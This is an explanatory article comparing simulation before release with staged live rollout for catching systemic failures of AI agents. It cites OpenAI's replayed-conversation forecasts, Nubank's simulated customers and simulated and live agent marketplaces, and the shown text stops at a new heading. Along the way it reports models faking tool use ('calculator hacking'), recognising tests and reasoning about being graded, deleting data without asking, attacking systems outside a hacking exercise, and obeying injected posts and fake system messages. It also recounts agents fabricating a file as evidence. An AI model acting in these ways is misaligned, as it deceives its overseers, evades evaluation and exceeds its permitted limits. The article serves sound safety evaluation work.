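# Simulation before release versus staged real-world rollout for catching systemic failures of AI agents

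## Two ways to look for failures that no single agent shows

An AI agent is software that gives answers and also takes actions, such as ordering stock, changing a codebase or issuing a refund. Most agents today are driven by a language model. After release, an agent becomes part of an *ecosystem*, meaning all the agents, people and shared services that affect one another in a given setting. A *systemic failure* exists only at the level of the ecosystem. It arises from interaction or shared dependence and harms parties beyond the agent that set it off.

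An operator, meaning an organisation that runs agents, can look for such failures in two ways. It can run a whole population of agents in a simulation before release. Or it can release the agents to a small part of the real world, watch what happens, and widen the release in steps if nothing goes wrong. If either method finds no failures, the operator still has to decide what that implies about full deployment.

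### Why safe agents can make an unsafe system

Suppose several hundred shops each use a purchasing agent to restock their shelves. Before it orders, the agent queries a wholesaler's online service for price and availability. Every shop has tested its agent against that service and got quick replies and correct orders. Then one morning all the agents query the service within the same few minutes. The service slows down, and agents that get no reply send their queries again, which adds to the load. Soon no shop can order anything, including those that don't use an agent.

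No shop's test could have found this, because the problem is the total number of queries. Querying a price is harmless, and repeating a query after getting no reply is reasonable.

The Monday rush in this example is a *trigger*, a passing event that causes a vulnerable system to fail. If the repeated queries keep the service down after the rush ends, the result is a *metastable failure*, one that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. The harm to shops without agents is a *spillover*, an effect of a new version on those who do not run it. Statisticians also call this interference or an indirect effect.

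"A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents," wrote Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute. They considered the easy case, in which one organisation controls every agent, and still found many possible failures. In one invented example, a retailer has an agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the cash tied up in unsold inventory. The stock agent orders more, so the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks everything as critical. The cash agent responds by requiring the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into lots of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and its profit.

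These failures are hard to catch by testing one agent at a time because each agent's input is partly another agent's output. An agent's behaviour depends on its history of messages and events, so after several rounds it may act quite differently than it did at the start. A test that sends one prompt and grades one reply can't detect that change.

A further obstacle to testing across organisations is that nobody can assemble the whole system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier analysis to agents that deal with other companies' agents, either under agreed rules or on the open internet with no shared rules. In these settings, an operator cannot inspect the other companies' agents or copy them into a laboratory, but it can build plausible stand-ins or persuade those companies to test jointly.

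*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) makes the argument formally, using computability theory. It defines an agent as unsafe if the agent ever requests the execution of a program from some dangerous class. It then shows that agents that can each be proved safe separately may still produce unsafe behaviour as a group. The proof establishes that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

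They also calculate how much testing even one agent may need. Suppose its context, the record it acts on, holds L entries, each a whole number from 0 to B. A tester who can only observe the agent's choices, and who must be right about every possible agent, may need to check (B + 1)^L + L − 1 contexts. With ten entries and ten possible values for each, that is just over ten billion. The bound assumes a worst case, an agent built to hide a single bad step, so it doesn't estimate how much testing ordinary products need. Still, passing tests only shows how an agent behaves in a sample of the contexts it could face.

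Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that how agents are connected, meaning which one passes what to which, matters more than how well the individual models are aligned. Their set-ups include a chain in which four agents handle the same case, in all 24 possible orders, and a parallel arrangement in which the agents' assessments feed a decision agent. Theirs is a position paper, and its ranking of causes is open to dispute, but the case for testing whole systems requires only that the connections matter at all. On that basis, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises deployers to test for behaviour that emerges between agents even when each agent has passed its own evaluation.

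Deliberately built multi-agent systems are less common than the literature might suggest. Based on conversations with companies in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues reported that organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, apart from coding tools that start helper agents. Customer-facing agents mostly had narrow tasks, and often only one was active at a time. But an operator can also end up with a multi-agent system it didn't plan, such as when two employees' assistants edit the same calendar or a customer's personal agent contacts a help desk built for humans.

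### Simulation and the forms of staged rollout

A *simulation* is a test in which models stand in for some or all of the users, tools, services or other agents. The agents under test are usually the real ones, with the prompts and tools they will have once deployed. The simulated part can be a few equations for a queue, or an elaborate copy of a company's systems with another language model playing the customers. The tester can add agents until something breaks, cut off a tool, or insert a malfunctioning agent. The tester can also rerun the simulation from the same starting point, which is necessary because the agents' outputs vary by chance.

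*Fidelity* is how closely a simulation reproduces those aspects of the real setting's behaviour that matter for the question asked, so a bare queue model may have high fidelity for the question of whether the wholesaler's service will be overloaded, but none for whether shopkeepers will stop checking their agents' orders.

A *staged rollout* releases a new version to the real world in steps, and at each step the operator decides whether to continue, hold or withdraw. Each step has an *exposure share*, p, which is the fraction of the population running the new version, and an *observation window*, T, which is how long the operator watches before the next decision. Withdrawing the new version, called a *rollback*, returns the exposed population to the previous version.

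The mildest live method is *shadow running*. The new version receives live inputs, and the operator records its outputs without acting on them. Google's software engineering guide *Canarying Releases* describes one form of this, called teeing. The existing system answers the user while the new one processes a copy of the request, and the new system's answer is discarded.

A *canary* is a small, short live release that the operator compares with a *control* that still runs the old version. The two often share databases and networks, and Google warns that a bad canary can therefore harm the control too, which is a spillover in the sense above. If the canary looks healthy, the operator starts a *ramp*, raising p in steps, perhaps to 5%, then 25%, then 100%.

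A *pilot* is a time-limited real deployment to a chosen group, place or set of firms, often with extra supervision. A pilot may put one whole hospital or town on the new system, whereas a canary usually takes a share of traffic from everywhere. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a regulator lets firms test a product under agreed limits and supervision. Engineers also use "sandbox" to mean a sealed-off computer environment with no real customers, which is a setting for simulation.

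The table arranges these methods roughly by how much of the real world each contains and how many people it exposes.

| Method | What is real | What is modelled or missing | People exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Usually the agents under test | Some or all users, services and other agents | None |
| Shadow running | Live inputs | Any reaction to the new version's outputs | None directly |
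| Canary | Inputs, actions and reactions | A population that mostly runs the new version | A small share, briefly |
| Pilot | Daily use in a chosen group | Everyone outside the group; often, normal levels of supervision | The chosen group and those it deals with |
| Regulatory sandbox | Real use under a regulator's supervision | Customers and volumes beyond the agreed limits | Customers of the participating firms |
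| Late ramp | Most of the setting | The shares not yet reached | A large and growing share |
| Full deployment | Everything | Nothing | Everyone |

The order is only approximate. A long pilot in one city may expose fewer people to the agent than a one-hour canary release on a popular website, but include far more of the everyday activity around it.

### Five types of systemic failure

A *recurring fault* appears in some share of individual interactions, however many agents are running, and the harm adds up. If an agent passes one customer's details to the wrong party once in a thousand conversations, ten million conversations produce about ten thousand leaks, each of which may look minor. Reid and colleagues point out that leaks can also combine, as different agents piece together data that no single leak would have revealed.

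A *threshold failure* appears only above some adoption share or load. The overloaded wholesaler is one case. Another, also from Reid and colleagues, involves a team of agents that share a pool of credits for a paid online service, refilled once a day. With invented figures of 10,000 credits in the pool and 90 used by each agent, the pool supports 111 agents. With 112, it runs out before the refill, and any agent with work left to do stalls, even if it has used few credits. Below the limit, the failure doesn't occur even in a mild form.

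In a *synchronised failure*, a common trigger or a common underlying model causes many agents to make errors at the same time. The trigger can be as ordinary as one insurer trimming its price, after which thousands of shopping agents move their users to it on the same day. A shared model has the same effect but is less visible. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, cited by Reid and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. So even agents from different suppliers may not fail independently.

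Averages hide this type of failure. If a thousand agents each err on one day in a hundred, their average error rate is the same whether they err independently or all together. But with independent errors, about ten agents fail every day and the operator learns to cope, whereas with simultaneous errors, none fail for ninety-nine days and all thousand fail on the hundredth.

A *slow failure* develops as people and agents adapt. A small one occurred in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. An agent running OpenAI's o3 model referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. A second agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the agents then treated the file as evidence that the list was real. Reid and colleagues report that four agents searched for four days while humans kept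 telling them there was nothing to find. This kind of failure can occur whenever one agent treats another's output as evidence, so it isn't specific to those models, which are now old. People adapt as well. Reviewers who approve hundreds of sound requests begin to approve without reading, and over months they may lose the skill to judge.

The last type is a *failure between operators*, which no single operator can observe. For example, malicious text on a public forum can instruct any agent that reads it to pass the instruction on. Each company then sees only one odd message or unexpected connection, and no company's logs record the spread between companies. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers counted 506 such attempts within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Many of these attempts may have failed.

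After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms that were much simpler than today's agents, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. A station owner who looked only at her own accounts would have seen only that her business was doing well.

Real events can belong to several types at once. The wholesaler's collapse is a threshold failure, but the Monday timing also synchronises the agents, and no single shop can see the combined load. The types are useful because each sets a different requirement for a test. A test needs enough interactions to catch a recurring fault, enough agents to catch a threshold failure, and the right trigger or mix of models to catch a synchronised failure. It needs enough time to catch slow failures, and data from more than one operator to catch failures between operators.

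### Full scale or real behaviour

In a simulation, a tester can set p to 1 on the first day and run every shop's agent at once, limited only by computing cost. But the simulated shopkeepers, suppliers and rival agents do only what their models allow. Reid and colleagues suggested in 2025 that testers correct for this by multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, using a larger factor where they trust the simulation less. That helps when the simulation has produced the failure at least once. If the models leave out whatever causes the failure, the simulated rate is zero and multiplying it by a safety factor doesn't change it.

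Early live stages involve real customers and suppliers, with some odd habits that no modeller would have thought to include. But at p = 0.01, 99 of every 100 shops still run the old version, so the new agents rarely interact with one another.

The harm can be written as H(b, p), where b is the behaviour of everyone involved and p is the exposure share. The operator wants to know H(real, 1). A simulation gives H(modelled, 1), and a canary release gives something like H(real, 0.01). To estimate H(real, 1), the operator has to assume either that the models in the simulation behave enough like the world, or that harm in the canary grows with p in some known way. Assuming that harm grows in proportion to p is adequate for a recurring fault but wrong by definition for a threshold failure.

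## Replayed conversations and simulated customers, checked against production

An operator can measure how well a simulation matches real use by forecasting a failure rate before release and comparing it with the failures counted afterwards. OpenAI and Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, published such comparisons in 2026. OpenAI had new models respond to old ChatGPT conversations, and Nubank had its customer-service agents talk to simulated customers. Both methods test one agent in one conversation at a time, so the results are mainly evidence about recurring faults.

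### How OpenAI replays a deployment

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out OpenAI's method in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*) and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
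3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the measuring procedure for each, and count how often each one occurs. That frequency is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same frozen procedure to live conversations with the new model and compare.

If someone asked the old model about a tax form in January, the new model answers that question in the simulation, but the person never sees the answer, so the exchange ends there.

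The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI has since replaced these models several times, but that matters little for judging the method. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded enterprise customers, OpenAI's own staff, software that calls the models directly, and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

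The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern unsafe or forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the live replies. If it misses a kind of failure in the simulated replies, it will probably miss it in the live ones too, so a forecast can match the live count while both are too low.

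### Forecasts and live rates

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing test for this, *challenging prompts*, uses real user requests that made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the forbidden-content categories. When the live rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the right direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, the replay predicted the right direction for 84% of changes that large.

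If small changes count too, the gap narrows to 20 against 16 correct out of 27. Three of the six misses by challenging prompts also came from one category, extremism, where that test recorded a failure rate of zero for every model. The scoring counts such a tie as a wrong answer, and there was one at each of the three releases. The penalty is fair because a test stuck at zero can't show a change, but without extremism the score is nine against seven out of ten.

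Forecasts of the actual rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

Across 60 pairs of forecast and live rates (20 categories at each of three releases), the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it looks, because any forecast that separates common failures from rare ones will correlate well with the live rates. Fabricated facts, for example, appeared in 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and extremist content in about 5. A calculation from the published GPT-5.4 figures gives a correlation of just under 0.9 for the replay. Using GPT-5.2's old live rates as the forecast, with no simulation,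 also gives just under 0.9.

That "nothing changes" forecast turned out to be hard to beat. Before looking at the results, the team had committed to a scoring rule. Suppose the grader flags K of N live replies in some category. A forecast rate p then scores

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score means that the forecast makes the live count less surprising. The replay scored better than "nothing changes" in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66).

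The replay came closer to the live rate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in three of the nine steadier ones. The first result is encouraging but depends on hindsight, because an operator doesn't know before release which categories will move, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on categories picked because they changed. Still, the replay sometimes gave warning of a change, which a no-change forecast can never do. GPT-5.2 misreported its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies, and the replay forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, close to the live rate of 207.

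The team registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set, scored the same way, did not significantly beat either "nothing changes" (p = 0.64) or challenging prompts (p = 0.13). The second set initially beat challenging prompts clearly, but the team then found an error that had put the challenging prompts at a disadvantage. After the correction, p was 0.047, and Williams and colleagues advise against calling that result confirmatory.

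### A forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21

The largest forecasting error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and by GPT-5.2 the rate in production was 11 in 100,000 replies. The replay-based forecast was for a fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to 35.2.

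Such a miss can happen because the test environment differs from the live product or because people are having different conversations by the time the new model arrives. To separate these causes, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had already had with it. With the same model and traffic, any gap between the replay and the live rate must come from the environment. To measure the effect of changed traffic, the team kept the model and environment fixed and compared replays on GPT-5.2's conversations with replays on GPT-5.4's.

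Most of the large errors, including calculator hacking, came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through a different software system from the live product, a mismatch it says it has since fixed.

This is good news for the method, since engineers can fix a software mismatch more easily than they can predict what users will do. But changed traffic had little chance to cause trouble in this study, because the releases replaced one chat model with a slightly newer one and the live sample for GPT-5.4 covered only the second and third weeks after release. If a new version can pay bills, the old conversations will contain few requests to do so, however many are replayed. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence about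 sudden changes in what a model can do.

Traffic also drifts when the model stays the same. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one deployment to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. Whatever the cause, recent conversations probably give a better forecast than a sample spread over months.

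Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that a replay can reveal a failure nobody was looking for. The team reran its automated search on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and concluded that the search would have found the behaviour before release. This was an easy case, because calculator hacking was the most common of GPT-5.1's tracked misaligned behaviours. The same method almost entirely missed the behaviour when it returned in a later model.

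For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 live conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. From this, the team concluded with 95% confidence that no new kind occurs in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. The calculation assumes that there are at most ten new kinds and that the search detects any that appear at least ten times. The only support for the second assumption is one common behaviour found in retrospect.

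OpenAI has kept using the method but has had trouble checking its forecasts. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate rates of forbidden content, and cautioned that both traffic and its internal processing drift over time. By the next release, the simulation software had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with GPT-5.5's live rates. The system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report that accompanies a model) instead gives the environment error for GPT-5.5, which again had a median factor of 1.5, with several misses too large to be chance. The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, contained no calculator hacking, but because of the earlier miss, this result needs to be checked against a count from live traffic.

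A regulator or a small company could get a rough forecast for a chat product by replaying public conversations instead of private logs. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 in which volunteers used much older models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data, and were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. Nobody has shown that replaying public conversations works for agents, whose sessions depend on tools and files that public transcripts lack.

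### Whether the model can tell it is in a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, so even an accurate count of its failures in a test would be a poor guide to live use. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Replayed conversations should reduce it, because real people wrote the prompts.

Williams and colleagues measured in three ways how well GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They first showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was real or a test. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of ordinary test conversations as tests, but only 5.4% of live ones and 5.1% of replayed ones. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file named "solution.py". Many of the live conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model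 or asking for help with homework.

They then searched the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases on standard alignment tests and in 0.018% of live traffic. The last measure was *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored. It occurred in 62% to 76% of alignment-test cases and 0.12% of live ones. On all three measures, the replay was within a factor of 2.6 of live traffic.

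Later results for agents that use tools are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. A mix of models produced the original sessions, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the simulation. Metagaming rates were almost the same in the replay as in live use, which is more reassuring.

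A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that a model can suspect it is in a simulation when tools return errors or a file has changed since the model last looked at it. Both also happen in real work, but a simulation that handles tools poorly would produce them more often.

It is unclear which way a model's awareness of being tested biases a result. The model may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody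 could get hurt, the exercise exaggerates the danger. But OpenAI's card notes that in past security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly declared parts of a real environment to be simulated before exceeding their permitted limits.

### Replaying agents that use tools

A chat reply depends mostly on the conversation before it, but an agent's next step also depends on files, servers and other people's changes, and a single session may include hundreds of tool calls. Recreating all of that exactly is often impossible. If an unreleased agent is connected to the live systems instead, it could do the damage that the test is meant to forecast.

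OpenAI's answer is to have a second language model write what each tool would have returned. The team tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. To help the second model, they gave it:

- the record of the original session, so that an identical call gets the identical answer;
- a copy of the codebase as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
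- a searchable store of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge, also a language model, then saw the real and simulated continuations of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the figure was about 42%.

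A session that passes this test looks real to a model but may not be accurate. For example, an invented server reply can be plausible and still differ from what the server would have sent. The record of the original session also becomes less useful as the new agent's behavior departs from the old agent's, and the operator most wants to examine those departures.

The available checks against live use are rough but favourable. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay showed more serious overreach, such as deleting data without asking, than with its predecessor, and OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company. But some of the replayed sessions came from employees already using an unfinished version of the same model, an advantage that a forecast for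 a true first release wouldn't have.

The Astra replay produced 34 serious flags, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. After OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model voiced suspicion that it was being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer. That filter misses unstated suspicion, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's written reasoning leaves out more of what a monitor would need. The comparison is decent evidence that Astra overreaches less than Sol in OpenAI's own coding work, but OpenAI cautions against using it as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, who use the agent differently.

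### Nubank's simulated customers

A replay stops after the agent's next turn, so it can't show how a customer would respond. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a simulator, Snowglobe, to continue the conversation. The researchers work at Nubank and at Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

Snowglobe generates simulated customers from a description of the agent and its tools, and optionally some past conversations. Each customer has a problem, a manner of speaking and a plan for how the conversation might develop, but reacts to what the agent says. When the agent calls a tool, for example to look up a delivery address, the simulator intercepts the call and makes up an answer consistent with that customer's story. The conversation ends when the problem is solved or looks hopeless, or when it reaches a length limit. Another language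 model then checks each conversation for specific failures.

Engineers run the current agent and a proposed revision against the same simulated customers. Only a revision that meets a standard set in advance goes on to a live A/B test, in which real customers get one version or the other at random.

The team checked the simulator on four versions of an agent that handled card deliveries, all of which had already served real customers. They compared 1,000 live conversations with 250 simulated ones for each version, using five pass-or-fail checks. They also tried a plain simulator, in which a language model played the customer without Snowglobe's planning. The table gives the average share of checks that each version failed.

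| Version | Live customers | Snowglobe | Plain simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the live scores, compared with −0.09 for the plain simulator, so a simulator's design matters. Snowglobe put five of the six pairs in the right order, but with only four versions, a random ranking would do at least that well one time in six. It also gave nearly equal scores to versions 1 and 3, which differed by 4.5 points with real customers, so versions that score about the same in this simulator may still perform differently in production.

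Simulated customers typed a median of 111 words per conversation, against 19 for real customers, and sent six messages instead of three. About a quarter of real customers sent only one message, while about a quarter of simulated customers reached the limit of eight. The extra text probably gives the agent more information, so the simulation may understate how often the agent misreads a terse request. It would also poorly predict how many messages the live service has to handle. Seven Nubank specialists, shown 100 transcripts, correctly identified 42 of 50 real conversations and 35 of 50 simulated ones.

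Nubank then used the simulator to develop a broader agent for managing cards. The team tried five versions and measured how often each handed a customer to a human unnecessarily. The first version did so in 22.4% of simulated conversations and the fifth in 16%. The three in between did worse than the first, at 28.8% to 34%, and testing them in simulation may have kept them from reaching customers.

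In the live test that followed, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the old card-delivery agent. Satisfaction was 36.69 points higher, measured as the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would discourage others from using it.

Alcobaça and colleagues credit this gain to "simulation-guided iteration", but the test compared two different agents. The new one handles more kinds of request, and customers may simply have liked being able to do more. To isolate the value of simulation, Nubank would have had to test the fifth version of the new agent against the first, or against one that engineers had improved over the same weeks without a simulator.

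A second live test comes closer. The team tried 29 set-ups of the card-management agent, with different underlying models and settings, in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with freely available weights. In simulation it completed more conversations properly than the model in use, but it failed 35.2% of the time when it had to look up the status of a card or delivery, compared with 2.4% for the model in use. Engineers revised the prompt to reduce those failures and tested the new set-up live. The share of sessions completed without a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

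Here the agent had the same job before and after the change that the simulation helped to find, so the gain does come from that change. But the result can't show how well simulation identifies the best set-ups, because Nubank reported no live test of any set-up rejected after simulation, and some of those might have done even better.

Development also sped up, from an average of 21.2 days per version for the old agent to 4.4 for the new one. The simulator surely accounts for some of this, since it ran 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught obvious defects, such as a server that lacked the component for reading tool calls. But the new agent started from the old one's prompts and tools, and the team had experience from ten earlier versions, so the 4.8-fold speedup is best read as an upper estimate of simulation's contribution.

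### Back ends, rare events and other agents

Nubank's simulation doesn't cover what happens after the agent calls a tool, so it can't test whether the bank's real systems reply on time, save the right address or issue two cards by mistake. OpenAI's tool simulator covers more, because it can run code and reproduce outages, but only those that occurred in the original session. Suppose the wholesaler's price service from the earlier example had replied quickly to the old purchasing agent. A replay would give the new agent equally quick replies, even if the new agent queries the service ten times as often and would crash the real one.

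Running more conversations doesn't help with this, because each one runs in isolation. A million replayed sessions put no load on a shared server, and a simulated customer at Nubank can't be affected by what the agent did for another customer. Adding conversations therefore doesn't help estimate the exposure share, p. In both studies, an operator gets an estimate, based on many separate runs, of how often an agent fails when it acts alone.

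Replaying more conversations helps catch rarer failures, up to a point. OpenAI says its study could detect failures as rare as about one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. The company therefore treats replay as a supplement to deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

OpenAI tests contact between agents separately. In one test, an agent with a browsing task could find a message board whose posts urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. The posts were written in advance, so no other agent replied. In internal testing, OpenAI had also noticed agents that work for the same user starting to write to one another, and it acknowledges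 that none of its measurements cover this.

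## Simulated populations of agents and comparable live trials

The replayed conversations and simulated customers that OpenAI and Nubank use keep every session separate. To find failures that arise between agents, a tester has to put the agents in one shared world, where each agent's actions change what the others face. Few simulated worlds of this kind have a real counterpart. The closest are a simulated marketplace that resembles a market Anthropic later ran among its staff, and a simulated vending machine that led to a real shop.

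### Building a simulated population

The builder first assigns each agent a role. In a simulated market, some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. Each agent has private information, such as a budget or a price list, that the others can learn only by asking.

A message protocol defines what each agent can do and which agents are told about it, and a clock sets when things happen, which makes it possible to simulate problems such as late deliveries. In Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business, each tool use advances the clock by five minutes to five hours, and suppliers answer e-mails overnight. The tester can add shocks, such as a supplier going bankrupt, and then measure outcomes across the whole population, such as the average price or the customers' total gain. These outcomes can be bad even when every agent has completed its task, for example because all the sellers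 agreed to charge more.

In a simulation, the tester can run every agent at once, repeat the run, and try dangerous triggers without hurting anyone. For example, Microsoft's researchers had a simulated restaurant announce that a competitor had closed because of E. coli, a test they could hardly have run in a real city.

### Magentic Marketplace

That restaurant belonged to a market that Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built in *Magentic Marketplace* to study trade in which agents represent both sides. All agents can send text messages, propose orders and check for new messages, but only the customers' agents can search or pay.

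All the customers and businesses are invented. A customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as parking or live music. Some restaurants serve the right dishes but lack the amenities, so the agent has to ask about them. A second version replaces restaurants with building contractors. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The team ran each experiment five times.

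A customer's gain from an order is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price paid, V is the value of having the request met, and F is 1 if the order includes everything requested and 0 otherwise. The team set V at twice the average price of the items. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a customer who pays $20 for the right order gains $20, and one who pays $20 for an order without the parking loses $20. Adding up all the gains gives *consumer welfare*.

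The team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three small open models. Newer models have since replaced all of them. When the search tool supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the highest possible welfare. Agents did worse when they had to write their own queries and page through the results, but the large models still beat the simple rule of always buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

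When the search tool returned 100 results instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that their design contributed to this effect, and they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the percentages may not carry over to other set-ups.

The clearest result is that agents favored whichever offer arrived first, accepting the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. The paper puts the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but its figures for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, 60% against 13.3%, give a factor of 4.5. A single customer whose agent takes the first acceptable offer loses a few dollars, but if every customer's agent does so, a restaurant gains more from replying quickly than from cooking well or charging less. The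 resulting race for speed is a prediction, because businesses in the simulation could not learn from their past sales.

The team also planted manipulative text in some business descriptions, ranging from fake awards to instructions posing as system messages. Almost none of it affected Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two of the small models, the fake system messages often diverted every payment to the business whose description contained them.

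### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market of this kind, which the company ran with real belongings in December 2025. In short interviews, 69 employees told Claude what they would sell and what they wanted to buy. Each employee got a $100 budget and an agent that traded on the company's Slack without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

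Project Deal was partly a simulation, because Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and exchanged goods for only one of them. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in that copy. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Agents made every trade, so the project also shows that a live trial can have an exposure share of 1 if the market is small and closed.

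People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

The owners didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

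Customers in both markets did worse with some models than with others. The preference for first offers and the successful manipulation appeared only in Microsoft's simulation. Both were unlikely in Anthropic's market because its agents took turns at random, so no seller could profit from speed, and Anthropic did not make the market adversarial.

Other failures appeared only with real people. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a request lists everything the customer wants, so an agent can't fail by knowing too little about its owner's life. A formula also determines the simulated customers' satisfaction, so the simulation can't show people being happy with a bad deal. The live evidence on satisfaction is limited too, because people were judging some deals that they knew might never happen.

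### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

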